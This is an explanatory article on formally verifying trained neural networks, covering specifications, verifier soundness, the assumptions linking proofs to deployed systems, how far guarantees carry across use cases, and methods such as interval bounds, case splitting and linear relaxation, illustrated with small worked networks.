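# When the behaviour of an AI system can be formally proven independently of its use case

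## What it means to prove something about a trained model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise description of how it should behave. Engineers have long applied it to processors, compilers and aircraft software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the first principled methods to work by Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s and describes avionics as an early adopter. In avionics, the tool Astrée proves the absence of run-time errors in C programs of up to a few million lines, and the compiler CompCert translates C code without introducing errors.

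Neural networks came late to formal verification and fit it awkwardly, because nobody writes down the rules by which a network works. It is still possible to prove things about them, but every such proof has the form "if these conditions hold, then that property holds", and much of the difficulty lies in the conditions. They determine how far a result carries over from one application to another, and how much of it still holds when the conditions are not met in practice.

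### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixels of an image or sensor readings, and the output might be a score for each possible label or a steering angle. The network computes its output in layers, applied one after another. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation. In matrix notation, a layer with weights A, biases b and activation g turns x into g(Ax + b). The most important activation here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

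Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on a large number of examples and adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the error. Urban and Miné point out that this phase is highly non-deterministic, and that its product comes only with probabilistic assurances tied to the training data. When training ends, the weights stop changing. The fixed mathematical function that is left is the trained model, and nearly all the proofs that follow are about this object. (If the weights go on changing in operation, a proof about yesterday's weights concerns a different function.)

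Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, that a neural network runs a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does. This makes it possible to prove things about a network even though nobody chose its rules. The notes compare two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The weights of the first are all 1, −1 or 0, and a reader can check on paper that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. It gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Yet the second network is as exactly defined as the first, because every input has one output, which anyone with the weights can calculate. A proof about the second network is therefore possible even though the network lacks a short description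 in human terms.

The second network gets every negative maximum wrong, although those three outputs suggest that it also computes the maximum, at least roughly. For (−1, −2), the maximum is −1 and the network gives about 1.07. The last layer multiplies three ReLU values, none of which can be negative, by positive weights and then adds 0.07, so the output is at least 0.07 for every input. This is a very small proof. It follows from the weights and covers infinitely many inputs, while the three outputs alone couldn't establish whether the network computes the maximum.

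### Tests, proofs and verifiers

A test runs the system on one input and checks the output, so its result holds only for that input, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. For this reason, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, consider testing insufficient for vehicle control or avionics software. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. This seldom helps with neural networks, because they usually have too many possible inputs to try. For example, the number of possible 28 by 28 pixel grey images, with 256 shades per pixel, has 1,889 digits.

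A proof also needs something to prove. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs or states. The usual form, found for instance in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), is

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out,

or in words: whenever the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. The first set is the input domain.

Writing a specification can be harder than proving it. An animal classifier is correct, presumably, when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels depict a dog. Bollig adds that if we could, we would probably have no need of a neural network. So verification turns to properties that people can write down. A small change to an image should leave the label as it was. A decision on a loan should come out the same for two applicants who differ only in gender. A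 small network meant to replace a large one should choose the same label as the large one on every input in some set. (The loan property compares two runs of one network and the replacement property compares two networks, so both need a slightly richer form than the one above.)

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the most studied property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of that image. A proof of this property covers only that neighbourhood, whereas a proof of a global property covers the whole input domain. Even a million local proofs around a million photographs would leave inputs outside those neighbourhoods uncovered.

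A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. It usually searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the domain whose output violates the specification. The verifier proves that the network satisfies the specification by showing that no counterexample can exist, and disproves it by finding one. It may also stop without an answer, or run out of time, and report the result as unknown.

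A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one within the class it handles. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a family of methods that compute, for each output, an interval certain to contain the true value for all admissible inputs. If the whole interval is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the tool returns "unknown", because the interval may simply be too wide. These methods are therefore sound but incomplete. They can be made complete by splitting the problem into ever smaller pieces and repeating the calculation on each, but the computation this requires grows exponentially in the worst case.

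For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can certify something dangerous, while an incomplete one wastes effort on true properties it cannot confirm. Soundness is a claim about software, which may have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare verdict of "proven" cannot be checked that way. The rules of the annual competition between verifiers reflect this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

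A counterexample may also exist that no tool finds. To test for this case, the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, designed a set of problems called SoundnessBench for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every problem has a counterexample, and the team planted some where standard search methods have trouble finding them. A tool that answers "proven" on any of these problems therefore probably has a bug. Avoiding this error on every problem is evidence that a tool is sound, but far from a proof.

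Urban and Miné add that, even without bugs, many tools are sound only for an idealised version of the program that calculates with real numbers where the computer rounds, or only under implicit assumptions that somebody has to check by other means. They want these limits and the remaining guarantee to be explicit for every tool.

### A small network with one property

A network small enough to check by hand makes all this easier to follow:

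f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network has two inputs and one layer of two ReLU neurons. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −1 and 1, and the biases are zero. The output f is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. For the input (0.3, 0.8), the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5, so f = 0.5. For (1, 0), f = 1.

The property of interest is that f is at most 1 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

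for all x₁, x₂ with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1: f(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1.

The input domain is a square with sides of length 1. It contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of evaluations like the two above can prove the property. A counterexample would be a point in the square where f exceeds 1. The input (2, 0) gives f = 2, but it lies outside the square, so it is not a counterexample.

Even this modest statement assumes that the weights are exactly 1 and −1, that the inputs stay in the square, that addition and subtraction are done on real numbers without rounding, and that a bound of 1 on the output is what somebody wants.

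Nothing on that list gives the numbers a meaning. Suppose an engineer uses f to compare two thermometers on a tank. The readings are scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and the output goes to a valve that tolerates commands up to 1. The engineer wants to be sure that the valve never receives a command above 1. This is a claim about equipment, so algebra on f alone cannot prove it.

### From the model to the world

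The step from the algebra to the equipment has a general form, which Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, spell out for cyber-physical systems, that is, for machines in which software senses and controls physical processes. Their account has four ingredients: the real system w; the environment e in which it operates, with its weather, lighting, network delays and people; the model m, which is the mathematical stand-in for the system; and the artefacts d that designers used beforehand, such as training data and calibration logs. (Li and colleagues write x for the artefacts; d avoids confusion with the inputs of a network.)

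An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model and the artefacts. One can establish it at a desk, by a theorem or a computation, without reference to any particular physical system. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its real environment, and it has to be falsifiable, so that an observation could in principle show it to be wrong. An assumption, A, is a condition on all four ingredients together, and it can be true or false of a given deployment. The three fit together as follows:

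(m, d ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, d ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and artefacts satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the whole configuration satisfies the assumption, then the real system in its environment satisfies the operational guarantee. For the tank, Ĝ is the bound on f over the square, and G is the claim about the valve. A must include at least the conditions that the scaled readings stay between 0 and 1, that the program in the controller computes f, and that its output reaches the valve unaltered.

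Li and colleagues require an assumption to be both satisfiable and falsifiable. In their literature survey, they therefore discarded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nobody could say what would violate them.

Li and colleagues' own example of a proper assumption is "no distribution shift". Many guarantees about learned systems rest on statistics. For example, a monitor based on conformal prediction uses the errors a model made on past examples to bound its new predictions with a stated probability. This assumes that the observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. The assumption involves all four ingredients, because the system and its environment generate the new observations, while the model and the artefacts embody the old ones. It is satisfiable, since independent draws from one distribution would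 satisfy it, and falsifiable, since statistical tests can detect a shift. When the assumption is false, they conclude, one can no longer trust the stated confidence. The monitor's arithmetic is still correct, but it no longer applies to the incoming data.

Their wording is a little stronger than the formula supports. They introduce an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold, but in the formula the assumption and the abstract guarantee are together sufficient. If the assumption is false, the implication no longer establishes G, though G may still be true. For example, if both thermometers drift and the scaled readings arrive as 1.5 and 1.2, the input assumption is false, yet f gives 0.3 and the valve is fine. This is still a problem for assurance, because the engineer has lost the reason for believing that the valve will be fine.

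The operational guarantee G can be false despite a "proven" verdict for several reasons. The verifier may have been unsound, so that Ĝ was false from the start. A listed assumption may be false. Or the list may be incomplete, so that every assumption on it is true but G fails because of something left out. Checking the listed assumptions will not reveal this last problem.

It helps to sort assumptions by their subject, because different people have to check them. The tank supplies an example of each kind.

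| Subject of the assumption | What has to be true | How it could be false for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The function in the proof is the function in use | An engineer adjusts the weights after the proof |
| The inputs | Every input lies in the input domain | A reading arrives as 1.3 |
| The data | The data behind the guarantee resemble those met in operation | The scaling rests on summer readings and the tank runs in winter |
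| The arithmetic | Computed values equal those in the proof, or stay within a known distance of them | The controller keeps only one decimal place |
| The environment | Sensors, equipment and surroundings behave as described | A thermometer comes loose from the wall of the tank |
| The specification | The proven property is the one that people need | The valve tolerates only 0.8 |

Li and colleagues divide the physical side more finely, with separate entries for sensing, perception, timing, actuator limits, faults and human behaviour. Their scheme has no separate entry for rounding or for the choice of specification.

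Measurements can, at least in principle, provide evidence about five of the six assumptions in the table. The specification is the exception, because whether the proof covers the right property depends partly on what people want.

### When an assumption gives way

Assumptions are seldom exactly true, and even a slightly false one can make a proven property fail. Suppose the scaled temperatures lie between 0 and 1, but each thermometer reading can be off by up to 0.05. The readings can then range from −0.05 to 1.05, which violates the input assumption. The property also fails on this larger domain, since f(1.05, −0.05) = 1.1.

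A weaker guarantee still holds, however. The output of f never changes by more than the combined change in its two inputs. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, is therefore 1 if the change in input is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. Every possible pair of readings lies within a combined distance of 0.1 from some point of the square, where f is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.1. This is a quantified weakening, meaning that relaxing the assumption worsens the guarantee by an amount that follows from a theorem. If the engineer can find a valve that tolerates 1.1, the loose thermometers cause no further problem.

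Now suppose that a broken thermometer can report any number. For positive x₁ we have f(x₁, 0) = x₁, so the output can be arbitrarily large, and the bound on the square implies nothing about the valve. This is a lapse, meaning that nothing follows from the proof once the assumption is relaxed.

A property that has been proven for one domain can be false on a slightly larger one. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake, because two tools with contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the small network, for example, a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs would allow the point (1.0001, 0) to "refute" a property that is true everywhere on the square. In 2026 the organisers checked the inputs of counterexamples against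 the original constraints, with no tolerance.

The verdict "proven" for the square does not cover the enlarged square, so for someone who has only the verdict, the guarantee lapses once the tolerance is allowed. Someone who also knows the Lipschitz constant can add the two tolerances and get a bound of 1.0002. Whether the same relaxation makes the guarantee lapse or weakens it by a known amount therefore depends on what else has been proven. This also holds for distribution shift. Li and colleagues say only that trust is lost, but there are theorems that quantify how much a shift weakens a guarantee, with the shift measured, for instance, by total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event).

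Such a theorem multiplies a bound on how far the inputs can differ, so the engineer needs that bound to use it. The engineer can read the 0.05 off the thermometer's data sheet, but it is much harder to bound how far next winter's readings will depart from last summer's.

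## What "independent of the use case" can mean

The bound on the small network f holds for any inputs between 0 and 1, whether they represent temperatures, exam marks or bank balances, but the engineer's claim about the valve holds only for valves that tolerate a command of 1. Someone who asks for a guarantee independent of the use case could be asking for either kind of claim, and the two differ greatly in value.

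### What auditors would like to carry over

The wish for guarantees that don't depend on the use case comes largely from people who have to certify products. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) describe it in the whitepaper *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, which had contributors from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV Association, whose members inspect and certify technical products, and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. They note that the law already requires guarantees of proper operation for aircraft control software, and that auditors had no generally accepted criteria or tools for AI. They also ask how to get audit results that "remain valid under a wide range of conditions".

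According to the whitepaper, developers usually take a model that someone else trained and adapt it to their own task. If a certificate for the shared model also covered every product built on it, auditors could do the hard part once. But adapting a model usually changes its weights, so a proof about the shared model no longer applies.

In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues considered formal verification possible only in specific cases, "under very restricted boundary conditions", because the methods did not scale to large networks and arbitrary inputs. Researchers have kept working on the algorithms and computing power that determine how large a network a verifier can handle, but better hardware does not remove the need to describe the inputs.

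Verifiers could most commonly prove pointwise robustness, also called local robustness. Berghoff and colleagues stress that this property does not make the system robust. That would require pointwise robustness for all future inputs, which they call infeasible in most practical applications.

They recommended starting with selected safety- and security-critical use cases and finding the best combination of criteria and tools for each. The lessons would then go into a modular toolbox for other use cases, and later into guidelines and standards. This plan generalises the method, but each guarantee the toolbox produces can still be specific to one application.

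A sequel, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), added the Certification Readiness Matrix to track progress. Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life, together with the system's embedding in an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Its columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). Traceability and risk management scored highest, because auditors could largely adapt their existing methods. Most of the open work concerned security, safety, robustness and interpretability, and the whitepaper described breakthroughs to full auditability as unlikely in the near future.

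They also admit that the scores are rough estimates based on experience and intuition, so the exact numbers matter little. They scored the applications from ten workshop talks and kept the highest score in each cell, so a high score means that auditors can handle that aspect in at least one application. The lowest score would be more useful to anyone who wants results that carry over to other applications.

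### A proof and its domain

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), has since made the tie between a proof and a set of inputs explicit. It sets out a methodology for applying formal methods to neural networks. It defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment, and treats robustness as "inseparable" from the domain in which the network operates. Under the standard, anyone who claims that a network's output is stable has to state at least the input set, the output set and the expected property. A comparison of two networks counts as accurate only if both perform the same task on the same domain and the criterion has the same objective.

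Declaring a domain is difficult. One of the standard's examples is a system that captures faces. The faces should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70 per cent of the face to be visible. People can work with that description, but, as with dogs and cats, nobody can write down which pixel arrays fit it. The alternative is to declare the domain in raw numbers, for instance "every pixel value lies between 0 and 255". A program can check this condition on any input, but nearly all arrays that meet it look like noise, and few interesting properties hold for all of them.

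The same problem explains why local properties are much more common than global ones. ISO/IEC's example of a local property is that a photograph of a car keeps the label "car" under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Stating this property requires only the photograph and the rotation, whereas stating a global property requires specifying which inputs are possible. That is manageable when each input has its own meaning, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance systems the standard mentions, but much harder when the inputs are pixels.

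In *Verification of the learned model*, their guidance on autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan criticise local robustness more bluntly. They say that the usual neighbourhoods around a point are arbitrary and that it is unclear what assurance, if any, the analysis provides.

A classifier that accepts every pixel array can be locally robust at every point only if it gives every image the same label. Local robustness here means that the label never changes within a fixed distance ε of an array. A photograph of a cat can be blended into one of a dog in steps smaller than ε. No step changes the label, so both photographs get the same one, and the same argument works for any two images. A useful global property therefore has to be something else, such as a bound on the output or on the Lipschitz constant of the scores behind the labels.

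Later standards work keeps the link to the application. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft on statistical methods, makes the threshold for passing a robustness test depend on the task, domain, specific use case and context. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft 42119-3 on verification and validation, puts writing a formal specification before using any verification tool, and does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems. That draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is its second version. A companion document on testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), was published in November 2025 and has testers choose their techniques according to the system's risks.

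### For every what?

A guarantee is general because it holds for every input, every data distribution, every setting of the weights or every output. What remains to be settled for each application depends on which of these the guarantee covers.

Verifiers usually prove that a property holds for every input in a declared domain. Within that domain, the proof applies no matter who supplies the inputs, even an attacker, or in what order and how often they arrive. The people who deploy the network have to make sure that inputs stay in the domain and that the outputs the specification allows are acceptable for their purpose. The proof also covers only one trained model, so it no longer applies after retraining.

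Some statistical guarantees hold for every data distribution. Suppose an engineer has recorded how far a model's predictions were off in 99 past cases, and a new case arrives. If all 100 cases are independent draws from one distribution, none is more likely than another to have the largest error. The chance that the new error exceeds all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1 in 100. This bound holds however good or bad the model is, and it applies to predictions of house prices as well as tank temperatures.

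"Every distribution" here means that the distribution can be anything, but the assumption of no distribution shift remains. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods gives the example of a recogniser of German speech intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80 per cent of the actual speakers are men, every speaker is still in the intended domain, yet the observed performance can change. If the recogniser gets 2 per cent of words wrong for men and 10 per cent for women, the overall error rate is 6 per cent with the planned mix. It is 3.6 per cent with 80 per cent men and 8.4 per cent with 80 per cent women.

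Overall rates also don't show whom the errors affect. Berghoff and colleagues warn that a system can do better on average but much worse for a subgroup, such as black people in skin cancer detection. Whether an average is good enough depends on the application.

A property can also hold for every setting of the weights. The output of f is a sum of two ReLU values, so it is never negative, even if an engineer retrains the first layer to any other weights and biases. The upper bound of 1 depends on the weights. Changing the weight of x₁ in the first neuron from 1 to 2 gives an output of 2 at (1, 0). A guarantee for all weights holds despite retraining and bad data, including data that an attacker has tampered with. However, it also holds for a network that has learnt nothing, so it cannot guarantee accuracy at the task.

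Finally, a property can hold for every output that the learned component could produce. For the tank, a guard achieves this with a line or two of ordinary code between the network and the valve, which replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any number above 1 with 1. An engineer can see that the valve receives at most 1 without knowing the network's weights, architecture or training data. The engineer still has to choose the limit, make sure that no other path leads to the valve, and check that the replacement value is safe. The guard must also handle "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an impossible calculation. In most programming languages this value counts as neither below 0 nor above 1, so a guard that checks only for those two cases would let it through.

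For a single property of what reaches the valve, these guarantees can be ordered from strongest to weakest. If the property holds for every output of the learned component, it holds for every setting of the weights, and therefore for the trained model on every input in the domain. Neither implication works in reverse. A property that holds for every input in the domain also holds with probability 1 under every distribution of such inputs. The converse is also true, because each input has a distribution that produces only that input. Most statistical guarantees give a probability below 1, which makes them the weakest, but they are the only ones available for a property that fails on some inputs.

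### Four properties, from easy to impossible

A bound on the output range can be proven independently of the use case in all of these senses, as the valve example shows. Only the limit has to come from the application.

Monotonicity in one input means that raising this input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. The network f is not monotonic in x₁, because with x₂ at 0.5, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. A verifier can check monotonicity for all pairs of inputs in a domain, and some architectures are monotonic however they are trained. Monotonicity is harder for a guard to enforce, because the property compares two runs and the guard checks one output at a time. Without memory, the guard could enforce it only by assigning a separate, non-overlapping band of outputs to each value of the input, which would leave the network very little influence over the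 output.

Whether an output should rise or fall as an input increases depends on the application. "Higher blood pressure never lowers the dose" is sensible for a drug that reduces blood pressure and dangerous for one that raises it. The theorem is the same in both cases, and the model's weights could be too.

A typical requirement for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, is "turn left if an intruder approaches from the right". The verifier receives this as a formula, roughly "if the first input is below this number and the second lies between these two, then output 4 beats the other outputs". The formula contains no reference to aircraft or to left and right, so as mathematics it is as independent of the use case as the bound on f.

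Suppose an installer connects a sensor that measures angles in the opposite direction. The theorem is still true, but the aircraft turns towards the intruder. Even with the right sensor, the rule doesn't establish that turning left prevents a collision. That is a question of reachability, the term ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses for whether a system can get into a given set of states, such as collisions. Answering it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action.

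A verifier cannot check that a system "never gives harmful advice", because there is no formula for that property. A list of forbidden answers would not define it, since "Take two tablets" is good advice for one person and dangerous for another. The difference may depend on a fact that the person never typed, so the question and answer together do not always determine whether the advice is harmful. A system that refuses every request would satisfy most attempts at a definition, for every input and every setting of the weights, but it would be useless, and refusing could cause harm in an emergency.

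Until one of the proposals for specifying harm formally succeeds, statistics is the more promising approach. Experts label a sample of answers, and a theorem bounds the rate of answers that they would call harmful. According to ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, formal methods require a detailed specification of the expected response in advance, while some statistical methods don't because the data capture the expectations implicitly. Here the labels replace the specification. But the experts chose them with some group of users in mind, so the result is still tied to an application.

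### Does generality cost content?

These examples suggest that a proof independent of the application can cover only properties that can be stated in terms of the numbers or symbols that enter and leave the system, without reference to what they stand for. This is because a proof needs a specification, and what counts as safe usually depends on the application.

Khlaaf and Ryan come close to this conclusion when they discuss Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks. They consider it promising for well-specified systems, which engineers could also have programmed conventionally. They don't think such techniques apply straightforwardly to arbitrary contexts, because even specifying the properties of interest takes domain-specific effort, let alone verifying them.

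The need for a specification looks hard to dispute. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap from a British research programme on autonomous systems, finds that formal verification, monitoring during operation and testing all need one. The best objection is that a proof can take its specification from another system. To prove that a small network always chooses the same label as a large one, nobody has to define what a dog is, because the large network's label counts as the right answer for every input. This is useful, and it works for any task. However, the small network then inherits the large one's mistakes, and somebody still has to work out what the application needs and whether the large network was good enough for it.

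The claim that safety depends on the application is well supported. Berghoff and colleagues contrast computer games with driver assistance and medical diagnosis, and see no need for a safety assessment where a risk analysis finds no critical consequences. A misclassified image that is only a nuisance in a game can be fatal in a car. Safe behaviour also varies within driving. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a UK Highway Code rule that tells drivers to move back to the left after overtaking, as soon as they can do so without cutting in. What counts as cutting in depends on the situation, and in France the rule would send the driver to the wrong side.

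The most serious objection to the argument is that some harms, such as crashes and meaningless output, are the same in every application. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace, a commercial tool that looks for bugs without executing the program, on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object recogniser. They found memory leaks, unchecked releases of memory and possible divisions by zero in the training code. The analysis required no information about what the recogniser was for. Such errors can be dangerous. Khlaaf and Ryan mention a case in which a "not a number" error caused uncontrolled acceleration. A proof that the output is always a number would be independent of the use case and worth having.

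This example fits the conclusion better than it seems to, because "the output is a number" is a property of the interface. Memory leaks are a property of the program itself, so the conclusion should be slightly broader to include them.

Harm to people is different because the outputs that cause it vary between applications, even though a death is equally bad in all of them. The same steering command can avoid a pedestrian on one road and hit one on another. Agreeing on which outcomes are terrible is therefore not enough to specify which outputs to forbid, because the effect of an output depends on the environment.

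The claim that safety depends on the application is weakest, and close to false, for outputs whose content is dangerous almost anywhere, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent. But we still can't prove that a system will never produce such instructions, because nobody knows how to specify all the forms they can take. The same instructions can appear in countless wordings and languages, or in pieces that look harmless one at a time.

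A proof can also cover a described class of uses, rather than a single use or all of them. Applications often share an environment even when their tasks differ. For example, given a model of how hard a moving robot arm can hit someone without injuring them, a proven limit on the arm's speed and force covers packing, sorting and any other task it performs near people. The guarantee depends on the arm, the injury model and what the arm is holding (a knife would change the safe limit), but not on the task itself. Developers of self-driving vehicles narrow the problem in a similar way. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most systems being considered for deployment rely on a carefully defined operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to operate, to make the specification tractable.

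Another objection is that, even if both premises are true, the conclusion is not much of a loss. Computer scientists can prove a sorting routine correct without asking what it will sort. The output has to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order, and this is all that most users want. Similarly, engineers need to prove the bound on f only once, and for each new installation they just have to compare the valve's limit with 1. General proofs can save a great deal of work, even if a short step specific to the application always remains.

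The more of the purpose one can express at the interface, the shorter that step is. One can express nearly all of it for sorting, but very little for recognising pedestrians. Khlaaf and Ryan regard the perception systems of autonomous vehicles as not amenable to provable constraints. Since people mostly use neural networks for tasks they cannot specify, a proof about a network usually leaves out much of its purpose. A network trained to replace a known table or formula is an exception, because the table or formula can serve as the specification.

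## Proving a property of one trained network over a set of inputs

Once someone has written a specification, a program called a verifier can search for a proof that the network meets it. The same verifier can handle a network that steers aircraft and one that grants loans, but each result applies to only one set of weights and one set of inputs.

### What a verifier needs

The verifier needs the network's weights, and they have to stay fixed. Someone who can only query the network cannot verify it this way.

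The verifier must also be able to reason about every operation in the network. ReLU networks are convenient because, as Bollig shows, each neuron amounts to a choice between two linear cases. If z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ is the weighted sum that enters the neuron, its output y satisfies

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Joining these statements for all neurons gives one formula for the whole network, containing only sums, multiplications by fixed numbers, comparisons and logical connectives. Bollig proves that if linear inequalities also describe the input domain and the output property, an algorithm can in principle decide whether the property holds. The theorem does not cover activations such as the sigmoid, which contains an exponential. A tool can still enclose the sigmoid between simpler functions and remain sound, but the theorem no longer guarantees an answer.

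Some specifications can't be written in the file format that verifiers read, so people move part of the specification into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which a network predicts how to run a power grid. The physical constraints on the grid involve sines and cosines, which the format could not express, so the proposers added layers that calculate how much a prediction violates each constraint. The verifier then only has to show that these numbers stay small. A new version of the format released in 2026 allows nonlinear operations, as well as properties that involve several networks.

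The last condition is that the network is small enough for the verifier to finish. How small that is depends on the method.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. A neuron's weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the upper end. It is highest when these are reversed.

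In the small network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU turns this interval into [0, 1]. The other neuron has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. A single pass therefore proves that f is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the required property, that f is at most 1, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

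The bound is too loose because the calculation does not account for both neurons having the same inputs. The first reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1), yet the calculation adds the two maxima as if they could occur together. In a deep network, this overestimate can recur at every layer, and the final interval is often far too wide to be useful. However, the calculation is fast and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

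### Splitting into cases

The verifier can split the square into the points with x₁ ≥ x₂ and the points with x₁ < x₂. In the first case, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the first neuron outputs at most 1. Since x₂ − x₁ is never positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and the sum is at most 1. In the second case, the neurons swap roles and the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole square, which proves the property.

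The verifier could also split the square itself into quarters. In the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5, each neuron outputs at most 0.5, so f is at most 1. The same holds where both inputs are at least 0.5. In each of the other two quarters, one neuron is always 0 and the other is at most 1. Four interval passes are therefore enough. This works well for two inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits the inputs for small networks and the neurons for larger ones.

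Now let both inputs range from 0 to 2. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the first neuron outputs at most 2 and the second outputs 0, so the bound on f is 2 and the proof of "at most 1" fails. But with both ReLUs decided, f is the linear function x₁ − x₂, which reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. That corner is (2, 0), where f = 2, so it is a counterexample.

The same reasoning makes splitting complete for any ReLU network. The network is linear in any case that fixes which ReLUs are active. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, then gives either a proof or a real counterexample. But n neurons can give up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons.

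### Linear relaxation

Better bounds reduce the number of cases. Instead of an interval, linear relaxation encloses each neuron between straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the line through the two endpoints of the graph. The line αz is a valid lower bound for every slope α between 0 and 1, so a program can search for the slope that gives the best bound without risking soundness. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, meaning it is always on or always off, and needs no relaxation or splitting.

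For f, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bounds are

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

Adding them cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves exactly 1. The relaxation proves the property without any splitting, because the lines preserve the dependence on the inputs that is lost in the intervals.

Linear relaxation doesn't always give a tight bound. Bollig's first network computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). On the same square, its output never exceeds 1, but intervals give a bound of 2. The second neuron is always on and outputs x₂, while the third is always off. Linear relaxation bounds the first neuron from above by the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1). At that point the first neuron receives 0 and outputs 0, but the line is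 at 0.5. Splitting on this neuron removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁, and otherwise it is x₂, so it is at most 1 in both cases.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole domain and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits on an undecided neuron or on an input and calculates a new bound for each part. It discards the parts where the bound proves the property and keeps splitting the rest. A tight bound can prove the property on a part while most of its neurons are still undecided, so the verifier rarely has to check close to 2ⁿ cases.

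Most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common search method, projected gradient descent, starts from a point in the domain, repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the property, and returns to the domain whenever it steps outside.

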